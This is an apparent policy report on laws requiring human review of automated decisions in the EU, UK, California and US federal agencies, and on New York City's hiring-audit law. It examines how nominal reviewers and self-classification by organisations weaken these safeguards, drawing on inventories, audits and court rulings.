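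The change to "necessary" would probably matter more in practice. A bank with many loan officers can't easily claim today that it needs software to decide alone. Under the Commission's text it could, although the applicant could still ask for human intervention afterwards. The bank would in effect move its staff from checking every refusal to checking only disputed ones, and the Medicare figures suggest that most people don't dispute a refusal.

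The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national data protection authorities, and the EDPS responded with a joint opinion in February 2026. They wanted to keep the prohibition in principle, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. But this was not one of their main objections. They asked legislators to clarify the changes to automated decisions, which the summary in the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* lists among those that need "fine-tuning". They used much stronger language about the proposed new definition of personal data.

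National governments seem to have been more doubtful. An early compromise draft from the Council of the EU, where they negotiate, appeared to drop the change to Article 22's structure, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council agreed its position on the package on 21 October 2026, as it announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Members of the European Parliament had tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the parts on data protection and online privacy, which the campaign group noyb analysed for its *Ranking*. The proposal has not become law, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

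Other parts of the package could affect reviewers indirectly. *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026) describes a European Trade Union Institute study which concludes that the proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights. Uber drivers have used requests for their own data to defend their employment rights. If such requests become harder to make, a worker may be unable to prove that a review was a formality, even if the definition of "solely" does not change.

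### Presence and the power to override

A law can require a person to take part before a decision goes out. It can also require that someone be able to override the system. An organisation can easily meet one requirement without the other. A caseworker whose screen has only an "approve" button takes part in every decision but can't change any. Her supervisor may be able to cancel any refusal, but if he sees only the daily totals, he takes part in almost none of the decisions.

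The EU's AI Act mainly requires that the human reviewer be able to override the system. Its strictest duties apply to uses of AI it classifies as high-risk. *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, says these include sorting job applications, managing workers, scoring people's credit and some uses that control access to essential public services. Software that only follows rules written by people does not count as AI under the Act. If the woman's agency uses a simple income-matching rule, the Act may therefore not help her, although Article 22 of the GDPR could still cover the agency's refusal.

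The duties begin with the provider. Under Article 14, a company that builds a high-risk system has to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
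- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely

The provider can build these abilities into the software or tell the deployer how to arrange them. Warning an overseer about automation bias is a modest safeguard, because in Skitka's study, training about it reduced only some kinds of error. The Act does not require the provider to show that overseers catch a particular share of the system's mistakes.

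Article 26 covers the deployer, which in the woman's case would be the agency. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system poses a serious enough risk. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them. An agency that uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people too.

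This division of work makes it harder for either organisation to leave everything to the caseworker. If the system gives her no way to reject an output, the provider has probably broken Article 14. If it has a reject button but her manager forbids her to use it, the agency has failed to give her the authority that Article 26 requires. But neither article obliges the agency to have someone check each refusal. A trained supervisor who watches for unusual patterns could satisfy both, even if no one looked at the woman's claim before the letter went out.

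The Act requires human confirmation of individual results in one situation. When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or another physical feature, at least two qualified people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for purposes such as policing and border control.

Article 86 covers significant decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most kinds of high-risk system. A person affected by such a decision who believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a caseworker made the final choice. The article entitles her only to an explanation, so to have someone decide her claim again, she would need Article 22 of the GDPR or the ordinary right of appeal in her country's benefits law.

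The EU has also postponed most of the high-risk duties. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and benefits. Raposo (2026) reports in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that systems built into regulated products have until August 2028. Raposo considers the original demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the EU has delayed them without fixing them. For somebody refused a benefit this year, the agency's duty to give its overseers competence and authority is therefore still mostly advisory.

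### The United Kingdom

The UK has gone further than the Commission proposed. On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 in its version of the GDPR. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by automated means alone, without a contract, law or consent that specifically allows it. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information.

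In return, Article 22C requires the organisation to provide four safeguards. It must give people information about the decision and let them put their case, get a human to intervene, and contest the result. If the refused woman lived in Britain, the agency's software could refuse her without a caseworker, as long as the agency provided these safeguards. The law therefore requires human review only when the person asks for it, instead of for every decision.

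Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it. Anyone applying this test has to consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. This is clearer than the EU's legislation, because there the word "meaningful" comes from guidelines rather than the text itself. But the article doesn't specify how much time, information or authority a reviewer needs. Under Article 22D, a minister can decide by regulation whether particular kinds of case count as having meaningful human involvement. A government could use this power to stop token reviews, or to declare that a brief check is enough.

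In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for the law to require more of reviewers. It reported that the law on AI was "patchy and confused" and that people often did not know when AI was affecting them. In the passage on automated decisions, quoted in *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), the committee found that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not make involvement meaningful. It said a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to form an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, who advises a government department on science but wrote in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer also needs the time and permission to act on that view.

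*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee also recommended that organisations tell people whenever they use AI in a way that significantly affects them, and explain fully what they use it for. That duty would apply to systems that advise a caseworker as well as to those that replace one. The government had two months to reply, but the deadline passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

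### The duty to inquire

An older British rule may help the woman more than the new articles, because it applies whether or not a human took part in the decision. It requires public officials to take reasonable steps to inform themselves before they decide. Lawyers call this the Tameside duty, after a 1970s dispute between the education secretary and a local council over schools. *AI in local decision making*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, applies the duty to councils that use AI. A council that can't explain where the key inputs to its decision came from, or how relevant and reliable they were, may find the decision hard to defend in court.

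On this argument, the software's recommendation is only advice to the caseworker. She makes the decision, so she has to find out enough to make it properly. If the two income figures on file conflict, a reasonable official would ask why before refusing the claim. The caseworker approved the refusal without asking, so she failed to make the necessary inquiry, and a court can set the decision aside. Her signature now counts against the agency because it identifies her as the official who failed in her duty to inquire.

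An agency has a decent argument that its caseworkers may rely on software. Officials can't investigate everything themselves, and the law has long let them rely on summaries and recommendations from others. Courts generally let the public body decide how much to inquire, and intervene only if no reasonable body could have thought that it knew enough. An agency could point to tests showing that its software is right 99% of the time and argue that a caseworker may reasonably rely on it, much as she would on a medical report.

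That answer is more convincing for an ordinary claim than for the woman's, because her file contained a warning. The answer also requires the agency to have tested the software and to know what data went into it. The Tameside duty therefore puts some pressure on agencies to collect evidence that Green found missing from most oversight policies. But it binds only public bodies, so it wouldn't help someone whose bank or employer had made the decision. The claimant also has to bring a case.

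### California's rules for employers

If the employer that dismissed the woman had used software to decide whom to dismiss, a new Californian law would require more of the human reviewer than any of the European rules. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The state senator who wrote it described it as the first law of its kind in the US, according to the California Senate's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026).

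The full text is in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), a page on a site that tracks legislation. It sets up three levels of reliance on an automated system:

| How far the employer relies on the system to discipline or dismiss someone | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| Solely | The employer may not do it |
| Primarily | A person must corroborate the decision, and the worker must receive a notice |
| To a lesser degree | No corroboration or notice |

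At the middle level, the employer has to direct someone to check the output against supporting information, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. An uncorroborated output therefore can't support a dismissal in California, whereas under the AI Act the overseer has a power to override the output, which stands if they do nothing.

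Amazon's warehouses show why the difference matters. *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026) recounts that in 2018 a lawyer for the company described a system that generated warnings and dismissals over productivity without any input from supervisors. Amazon said that supervisors could override it. If so, they had the ability that the AI Act requires, but a worker could still lose her job without any of them looking at her case, and SB 947 would require someone to look at it.

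However, the reviewer may corroborate the output using the same data that produced it. Suppose a worker's scanner stops recording for an hour and the software reports that she was idle. A manager who checks the report against the scanner's log will find that they match, and the law appears to let the employer count this as corroboration. To discover the fault, he would have to ask her or look at the parcels she packed. The refused woman's false income record would also pass such a check, because her caseworker would find the same figure that the software used.

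Another weak point is that the text doesn't define "primarily." An employer can argue that the productivity score was only one of several things it considered, so it didn't have to provide a reviewer or a notice. The legislature partly anticipated this. Once someone shows in a legal proceeding that the employer used an automated system, the employer has to prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

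A dismissed worker covered by the law gets a notice that the employer relied primarily on software and that a person corroborated the result. In the notice, the employer must also name a contact and explain that she can ask for a description of her data. The law gives her no right to put her case to the reviewer or to have someone else reconsider the dismissal. She also isn't told in advance that such a system is monitoring her. In 2025, Newsom vetoed an earlier bill that would have required advance notice, complaining that it covered "even the most innocuous tools".

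She can't sue under the new law either, because only the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce it. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, so an employer that dismissed 300 people without corroboration would owe $150,000 if each dismissal counted as one violation, although a court could add punitive damages. Unions can waive the whole law in a collective agreement that provides its own protection from algorithmic management.

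### Other American rules

California's privacy regulator has written a more precise definition of human involvement. Its rules on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027 to businesses covered by the state's privacy law, but not to government agencies. They cover technology that replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it, in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A business avoids them only if a person does all of the following:

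- knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- reviews and analyses the output together with any other relevant information
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

This definition requires the reviewer both to be able to review the decision and to actually do so. A loan officer who has authority to reverse a refusal but clicks through without reading the file does not meet it. The definition comes closer than the other laws to the earlier definition of meaningful human involvement, but it doesn't mention time, so a business could still give reviewers too little to do any real analysis.

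If no such person is involved, the business has to tell people about the technology before using it and, on request, explain how it worked in their case. People can generally opt out of the automated decision, but the business can instead let them appeal to a qualified human reviewer. The opt-out also has exceptions for some decisions about hiring and education. A business can therefore avoid these obligations by having a person properly review the decision before it is made.

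Colorado's AI Act, signed in 2024, took a broader approach, covering systems that were a substantial factor in an important decision even if a person made the final choice. It would have let anyone who received an unfavourable decision correct wrong data and appeal, with human review "if technically feasible". Before any of this took effect, the legislature voted in 2025 to postpone the Act from February to June 2026. Colorado has returned to the subject repeatedly since 2024, so the original wording is useful as an example of drafting rather than a guide to claimants' current rights there.

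### What a nominal reviewer changes

The table compares the rules by the three questions.

| Law | When a person must take part | What that person must be able to do | What the affected person can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In significant decisions, unless a contract, a law or consent allows automation | Assess the case and change the result, according to the regulators' guidelines | Information about the logic; in contract and consent cases, also human intervention and a chance to contest |
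| EU AI Act, mostly from December 2027 | While a high-risk system is in use, but not in every decision | Understand, monitor, override and stop the system | Notice, and an explanation of the system's role |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Usually only afterwards, if the person asks | Be involved in a "meaningful" way | Information, a chance to put their case, human intervention and a chance to contest |
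| California, SB 947, from July 2027 | Before a dismissal or disciplinary measure that rests primarily on software | Corroborate the output or prevent its use | A notice afterwards and a description of their own data |
| California, privacy rules, from January 2027 | Never, but the business has extra duties if nobody does | Interpret and analyse the output, and change the decision | Notice, an explanation, and usually an opt-out or appeal |

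If software alone refuses the woman's claim in Britain, the agency owes her an explanation and a human review under Article 22C. But if a caseworker approves the refusal in 72 seconds and the agency regards that approval as meaningful involvement, Article 22C doesn't apply, and she loses her right under it to have a person look at the claim. She may still have an ordinary benefits appeal, but a customer of a bank or an online platform might have nothing comparable.

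A nominal reviewer can leave the person affected by a decision worse off than no reviewer at all. Wagner warned of this effect in his work on quasi-automation, and it can arise under any law that applies only when humans play a small enough part in the decision. A Californian lender may claim that its loan officer analyses each score, and an employer may claim that a score was not the primary reason for its decision. Whether New York City's hiring law applies also depends on how much weight an employer gives to the software.

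In principle, a token review doesn't count under the European guidelines, the Amsterdam ruling or the British definition. But the organisation is the first to decide whether its own review was a token one, and it has an obvious interest in finding that it wasn't. The woman can't see how long the caseworker spent on her file.

Lawmakers could remove much of the incentive to add a nominal reviewer by giving people the same rights whenever software substantially influences a decision. Article 86 of the AI Act does this for explanations, and the British committee's proposal would do it for disclosure. But such a rule also covers many decisions in which a caseworker really did do the work, and it obliges organisations to send notices about tools that hardly matter, which was Newsom's complaint about the 2025 bill. Lawmakers would also need to define "substantial influence", and people would still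 argue about borderline cases. These disputes would matter less, though, because an organisation could no longer avoid its duties merely by adding a signature.

The AI Act has a similar problem, because the provider makes the initial judgement about whether its system is high-risk. A system whose use is on the Act's list is not high-risk if the provider concludes that it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't materially influence decisions. The provider has to document this assessment, and can't use the exemption for a system that profiles people.

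Making the organisation prove its case is a remedy that takes fewer resources. Uber lost in Amsterdam because it could not show what its reviewers had contributed, and SB 947 puts a similar burden on employers. If an agency expects to have to prove that its caseworkers investigate claims, it has a reason to give them time to do so and to keep records of what they did. But the burden of proof matters only once somebody brings a case or a regulator asks questions, and until then the agency's classification of the woman's refusal stands.

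## What happened when US federal agencies policed themselves?

The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which contains the fallback tests, left US federal agencies free to ignore it. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy wrote in the document's 2022 legal disclaimer that it was not government policy and did not limit any lawful agency activity, including law enforcement, national security and intelligence work. Agencies could also decide that some or all of the principles didn't suit a system that served their mission. Police could choose not to disclose a system if notice would expose their sources.

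In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order with more than 100 requirements for agencies. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. The Blueprint was never binding, so it did not have to be rescinded. It is now on the archived website of the Biden White House.

### From advice to instructions

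By then, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises how agencies are run, had turned some of the Blueprint's ideas into instructions. Its March 2024 memo, M-24-10, required agencies whose AI affected people's rights to notify those people, offer them human consideration and a remedy, and let them opt out (Langevin, 2026, *Who Governs Government AI?*).

OMB's director replaced that memo with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which still applies. It keeps human oversight and appeals, but Langevin points out that it drops the opt-out and the specific duty to give public notice.

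Both memos bind federal agencies, but each agency decides which of its systems fall under the strictest rules and does most of the checking itself. Neither memo would have helped the woman refused unemployment benefit, because US states run that programme, though federal agencies make similar decisions about loans, disability benefits and veterans' care.

### The "principal basis" test

M-25-21's main safeguards apply only to high-impact AI. A use is high-impact if the system's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on things such as civil rights, health, or access to jobs and government services.

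Suppose a federal agency uses a model to score benefit claims for likely fraud. If a caseworker denies a claim because of its score, the score is a principal basis for the denial. But if she denies it because of bank records she checked herself, the agency can argue that the score was not a principal basis, even though she would never have opened the file without it.

Vought lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include deciding benefit claims, detecting fraud against government services, diagnosing patients and screening applicants for federal jobs. An agency can rebut the presumption if an official explains in writing why the use doesn't meet the definition of high-impact. The explanation goes to the agency's own Chief AI Officer, who must give it to OMB on request. The agency should also publish a summary.

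Under the memo, a use of AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so a caseworker's signature isn't enough to exempt it. But the memo's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it wouldn't cover a formula like Robodebt's, even if the formula wrongly accused many people.

### What agencies must do, and how they can avoid it

For each high-impact use, the agency must:

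- test the system before deploying it
- assess its likely impact, and have someone in the agency who didn't help develop it review the assessment
- monitor it for harm
- train the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- give people affected by its decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate"
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate

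The memo sets no maximum error rate or waiting time for any of these. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency must safely end it.

Agencies can legally avoid the listed safeguards in two ways. Pilots are exempt if they are small and short, the Chief AI Officer certifies them, people can opt in or out where possible, and the agency applies the safeguards where practicable. The Chief AI Officer can also waive a safeguard for a particular system on the grounds that it would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and review it every year.

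The head of the agency appoints this officer, whose other duties include promoting the agency's use of AI. Refusing a waiver may therefore delay a project that the officer is supposed to encourage.

OMB is a forum in Bovens's sense, since it can demand records and agencies must obey its instructions. But M-25-21 specifies no penalty, and OMB is also pressing agencies to adopt AI faster. The public can't enforce the memo, which Vought states in a footnote "does not create rights or obligations for the public". Someone refused a federal loan could still use any appeal that another law provides, but couldn't win by proving that the agency had skipped the memo's tests.

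### How agencies classified their systems

Agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. For 2025 they reported about 3,600 uses and labelled 12% of them high-impact, according to *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, an article in the federal technology news outlet FedScoop. Agencies initially presumed another 110 uses were high-impact but then decided they were not.

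The share of AI uses that agencies labelled high-impact varied widely. It was 59% at Veterans Affairs and 36% at the Justice Department, but the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) labelled only two out of nearly 450, as FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* reports. One HHS tool, still in development, would read essays from applicants for nursing scholarships and "do the first cut at scoring". HHS didn't even list it as presumed high-impact, although a low first score could plausibly keep someone from getting a scholarship.

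Agencies kept most of their risk labels when the rules changed. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, matched about 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of the 207 that agencies had flagged as risky under the earlier rules, M-24-10, 175 kept an equivalent label. Agencies downgraded the other 32, including nine that the Justice Department used for law enforcement. For more than half of the 32, they justified the change by saying that the output wasn't the principal basis for a decision.

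Vought's memo uses the phrase "a principal basis", so one decision can have several. An agency that asks only whether the AI was the main reason applies a narrower test than the memo's. The earlier memo, M-24-10, used the same phrase, and Just Security, a law and policy journal, criticised the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) for interpreting it narrowly.

Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision-making process. Her test would be harder to evade but would also cover many minor tools, such as one that sorts applications by date received.

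### The deadline of 3 April 2026

Agencies had a year to apply the safeguards to their high-impact uses or end those uses. Brookings found that the 2025 inventories lacked some of the required information about safeguards for more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses. Agencies first published those inventories before the deadline, so the gaps don't prove that any agency missed it.

For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies how they had complied. The table gives the main results.

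| Agency | What the agency reported or changed | What this establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in all nine safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment | Full disclosure, and a permitted way to deal with the other four |
| Labor | Reported one high-impact use; said it had paused or stopped any use that fell short | Compliance by its own account |
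| Energy | Relabelled two uses at a national laboratory, including Microsoft's Copilot assistant, as not high-impact | Legitimate if the new label is right |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Relabelled a records system; had one deployed high-impact use that didn't meet all the requirements | A probable breach in the second case |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but listed its independent review as incomplete | A probable breach if the system was in use |
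| State | Retired a pilot; gave no information about appeals for its two other high-impact uses | Missing disclosure |
| DHS, Justice, HHS, Commerce, Transportation | Posted no updated inventory | Missing disclosure |

The case against the EPA is the strongest. The agency itself had labelled the remaining system high-impact and was using it after the deadline without all the safeguards. Only a waiver or the pilot exemption could excuse that, and FedScoop found hardly any waivers. However, the evidence is a reporter's reading of an inventory, not an official finding of a breach.

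People may well have been able to appeal at the State Department even though its inventory didn't mention it, and the five departments that posted nothing may also have had every safeguard in place. But OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) instructed agencies to update their inventories, as appropriate, to reflect compliance with the deadline. It did not allow them to withhold a use merely to avoid embarrassment or hide a violation. Omitting this information may therefore have broken the reporting rules, whether or not the safeguards were in place.

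Energy's new labels are easy to defend, because office assistants mostly draft and summarise documents, and few decisions about anyone's rights depend on their output. The original labels may have been a mistake. But the timing is suspicious, because Energy removed them just as they would have required it to act, and it did not answer FedScoop's questions. Energy also had one of the few waivers in use, which exempted a document search tool at Los Alamos from independent review. The tool didn't need a waiver, because Energy had classed it as not high-impact.

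Even the Veterans Affairs entries are limited evidence. On OMB's form, agencies answer most of the nine questions by choosing from a list, so they can report that an appeal process exists without disclosing how many people have used it or won. GAO earlier recommended that DHS start verifying the accuracy of its inventory, and still lists that recommendation as open.

### Homeland Security's late inventory

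DHS posted its updated AI inventory in July 2026, more than three months after the deadline. The department had more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages and generally filled in the safeguard fields for them. But FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) also reports several changes that reduced what the public could see.

Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers. It gave no reason and deleted the safeguard information it had published. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) reclassified a licence-plate tracking tool as a pilot, although the Department of Homeland Security had listed it as operational since September 2025. ICE then deleted the tool's safeguard fields, all of which had read "in-progress". ICE could use the pilot exemption if it really had cut the tool back to a small, short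 trial. But if it had changed only the label, it was still using a high-impact system that was supposed to have safeguards or be switched off.

The Transportation Security Administration reclassified a screening tool as high-impact, which suggests that reviewing labels can benefit the public. But the agency marked the tool's appeal process as "not applicable". Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, objected that the tool could lead to someone being detained or prevented from travelling.

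ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated people with pending immigration cases from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. It retired a tool for screening job applicants' résumés within months of deploying it. The stop rule may have led to these decisions, but the coverage gives no official reason for either.

The inventory contained one plain inaccuracy. ICE now dates the deployment of a translation tool for immigration interviews to June 2025, but its previous inventory listed the tool as not yet deployed. For about a year, anyone relying on the public record would have thought ICE wasn't using it.

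### An inspector general disagrees

Outsiders can rarely check an agency's classification because they see only a line or two of explanation. The Small Business Administration (SBA), which lends to small firms, is an exception because its inspector general, an internal watchdog independent of management, questioned its managers.

MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* (2026) reports that the SBA published no inventory of its AI uses from 2021 to 2024. Its first inventory, published in March 2026, listed seven uses. The SBA was also among the agencies that had identified no high-impact uses by the April deadline.

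In September 2026 the inspector general reported on a pilot that used AI to look for fraud in pandemic relief loans, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The pilot wasn't in the inventory. The inspector general believed the pilot was high-impact, but the managers said it wasn't, even though the model might flag borrowers' loans as fraudulent.

The inspector general has the better argument, since fraud detection is on Vought's list of uses presumed to be high-impact. Under M-25-21, the managers would have to explain in writing why the flags weren't a principal basis for decisions. They could argue that a flag only starts an investigation and that a person decides what happens next, but a flag can still determine who has to defend an old loan. The SBA had no process for identifying high-impact uses and had never convened its AI governance board. As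 a pilot, the project might have qualified for the exemption anyway, but only if the Chief AI Officer certified it.

The SBA agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations, which include creating a process for identifying high-impact uses. The inspector general will close each recommendation when managers show evidence that they have carried it out. Requiring this evidence is a stronger check than an inventory form, but the check came more than five months after the deadline.

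### How human review can take hiring software off the list

Federal agencies have detailed advice on when AI used in hiring can avoid the high-impact label. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Office of Personnel Management (OPM) director Kupor (2026) wrote in August that AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. OPM's technology chief said the memo was meant to help "overly cautious" agencies that had assumed all AI in hiring was high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

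Suppose software summarises 500 job applications and recommends rejecting 300. Hiring officials can treat this use as not high-impact if they examine the full applications, reach their own conclusions and record reasons that refer to the applicants' documents. The agency then doesn't have to carry out M-25-21's impact assessment or other minimum practices for that software. Even software that scores and ranks candidates can be treated as not high-impact if an official can trace each score to the agency's adopted rating plan and the applicant's answers.

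Kupor does try to exclude rubber-stamping. If officials in practice approve the output without independently reviewing the record, the use counts as high-impact "notwithstanding the nominal review step". The same applies if an official rejects someone by just restating the software's reasons. These conditions are stricter than many of the oversight policies Green surveyed, and they leave written evidence that an auditor could check.

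At ten minutes per application, reading 500 takes 83 hours. Officials can save most of that time by reading only the summaries, but by Kupor's test the software then becomes high-impact. The memo is meant to speed up hiring, with a target of 80 days on average, so managers have a reason to shorten the review that justifies the exemption.

Once a use is off the list, agencies also no longer have to run the tests and monitoring that could show whether the review works. Kupor partly compensates by asking agencies to sample the accuracy of résumé screening, especially where it would eliminate an applicant. But this sampling doesn't measure how often officials notice the software's mistakes, and the experiments with human reviewers give good reason to measure that separately.

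Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the clearer instructions but told FedScoop that a tool can have "a really significant impact on an outcome" without counting as high-impact. An AI summary that leaves out an applicant's best qualification might have such an impact even if a conscientious official later skims the full application. Kupor replies that the high-impact label doesn't prohibit anything. That weakens the case for avoiding the label, since an agency could keep both the software and the safeguards.

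The agency makes the determination itself, and OPM supplies model wording for it and a template for requesting a waiver. OPM also plans to look at AI-assisted steps when it oversees agencies' hiring, which could provide some outside checking. A rejected applicant can use existing routes to reconsideration, but the memo gives her no new right enforceable in court.

### When there is nobody to review

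All of these arrangements depend on agencies having staff to do the reviewing. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". He blamed cuts to staff and contract support (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

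Rojas was talking about IT work, not decisions on farm loans or food benefits. He wanted software agents to do tasks and report back, with minimal privileges, on networks that the department had analysed and monitored continuously. This is looser human oversight, and it may be adequate for tasks whose mistakes staff can quickly reverse. He was also one official speaking at a conference, and an adviser from Customs and Border Protection spoke there in favour of keeping humans in the loop.

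Staff shortages also affect decisions about people. HHS receives hundreds of reports a day about the safety of children it has released from its care, and it says in its inventory that it has a backlog because it lacks staff to review them. In 2024 it described a tool that would extract information from the reports and recommend which ones to prioritise. A very similar entry for 2025 mentions only extracting information and checking that forms are complete, and FedScoop reports that HHS classed the tool as not high-impact for that reason. If such a tool did set the order of review, an urgent report could wait behind less urgent ones without any official having decided that it should.

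## What happened when companies policed themselves?

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, and the city has been able to fine employers for breaking it since July 2023. But each employer is the first to decide whether the law applies to its software, and nobody routinely asks it to explain its decision. Federal agencies also label their own systems, but the White House can at least ask for their reasons.

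### How human discretion takes software outside the law

Suppose the refused claimant applies for an office job in New York, and the employer uses software to score applicants. New York City's *Requirements for automated employment decision tools* allows this only if the software has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the software and which characteristics the software will assess.

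An independent auditor compares how often the software favours people of different sexes and races. If the software selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 40% ÷ 50%, or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. A sample audit in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) includes a ratio of 0.33. An employer with that result could publish it and keep using the software, unless another law against discrimination prevented it.

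These duties apply only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. The department, which enforces the law, recognises three such situations:

- the employer relies on the software's score, ranking or other output alone
- it gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- it uses the output to overrule a conclusion that it reached in another way

The second test has odd results. The law doesn't cover an employer that gives the score half the weight and a recruiter's impression the other half, as long as the score never overrules the recruiter. It does cover an employer that gives the score 26% and three other criteria slightly less than 25% each, though both may have bought the same software. The applicant can't see the weights, and the recruiter may never have set them as numbers.

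An employer isn't exempt from the law just because a person makes the final choice. The department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), counts screening at any stage as an employment decision. If software discards 400 of 500 applications before a recruiter reads the rest, the employer has relied on the software's output alone for those 400. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes the law as covering employers that depend "solely" on AI, but that is only the first of the three tests.

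EBG read its obligations more carefully. In its *Automated Employment Decision Tool (AEDT) Notice 02/28/2025* (2025), it tells applicants that the software is only one component of its review and that a human always makes the final decision, but it still gives notice and links to an independent audit.

The notice must also let applicants request "an alternative selection process or accommodation", but under the department's rules the employer doesn't have to provide an alternative process. The claimant could ask for a person to read her application instead, and the employer could refuse. If she had a disability, other laws might entitle her to an accommodation, but otherwise she would have to accept the software or not apply.

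### What 155 students could find

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested how the law worked for job seekers. In the autumn of 2023, 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. The searches and follow-up emails to the employers turned up 18 bias audits and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results are weak evidence about shops or warehouses.

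These numbers can't prove widespread noncompliance, although they look like it. The researchers list seven reasons why a search might find nothing, and the table's second column shows how the city's rules apply to each.

| Why a search finds nothing | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It doesn't use this kind of software | No |
| It has decided that its software is outside the law | Only if it is wrong about that |
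| It uses covered software but doesn't know about the law | Yes |
| It uses covered software while waiting for an auditor | Yes |
| It has an audit but keeps the results private | Yes, if it still uses the software |
| It sends its notices by email or post | No, but it must still publish the audit summary |
| It has put the documents where they are hard to find | Possibly, because the rules require a clear and conspicuous place |

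The students didn't submit applications, so they could not have seen notices that employers emailed to applicants. More importantly, nobody outside a company knows whether its software is covered by the law. Researchers can count the employers that visibly comply, but they don't know how many are required to. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can't tell whether an employer that doesn't visibly comply is breaking the law or exempt from it.

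The employers' replies suggest that much depends on how they judge whether the law applies to them. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said it did not. Many of them may have been right, but the law gives applicants no formal way to challenge that answer. The employers that replied were also a small, self-selected group.

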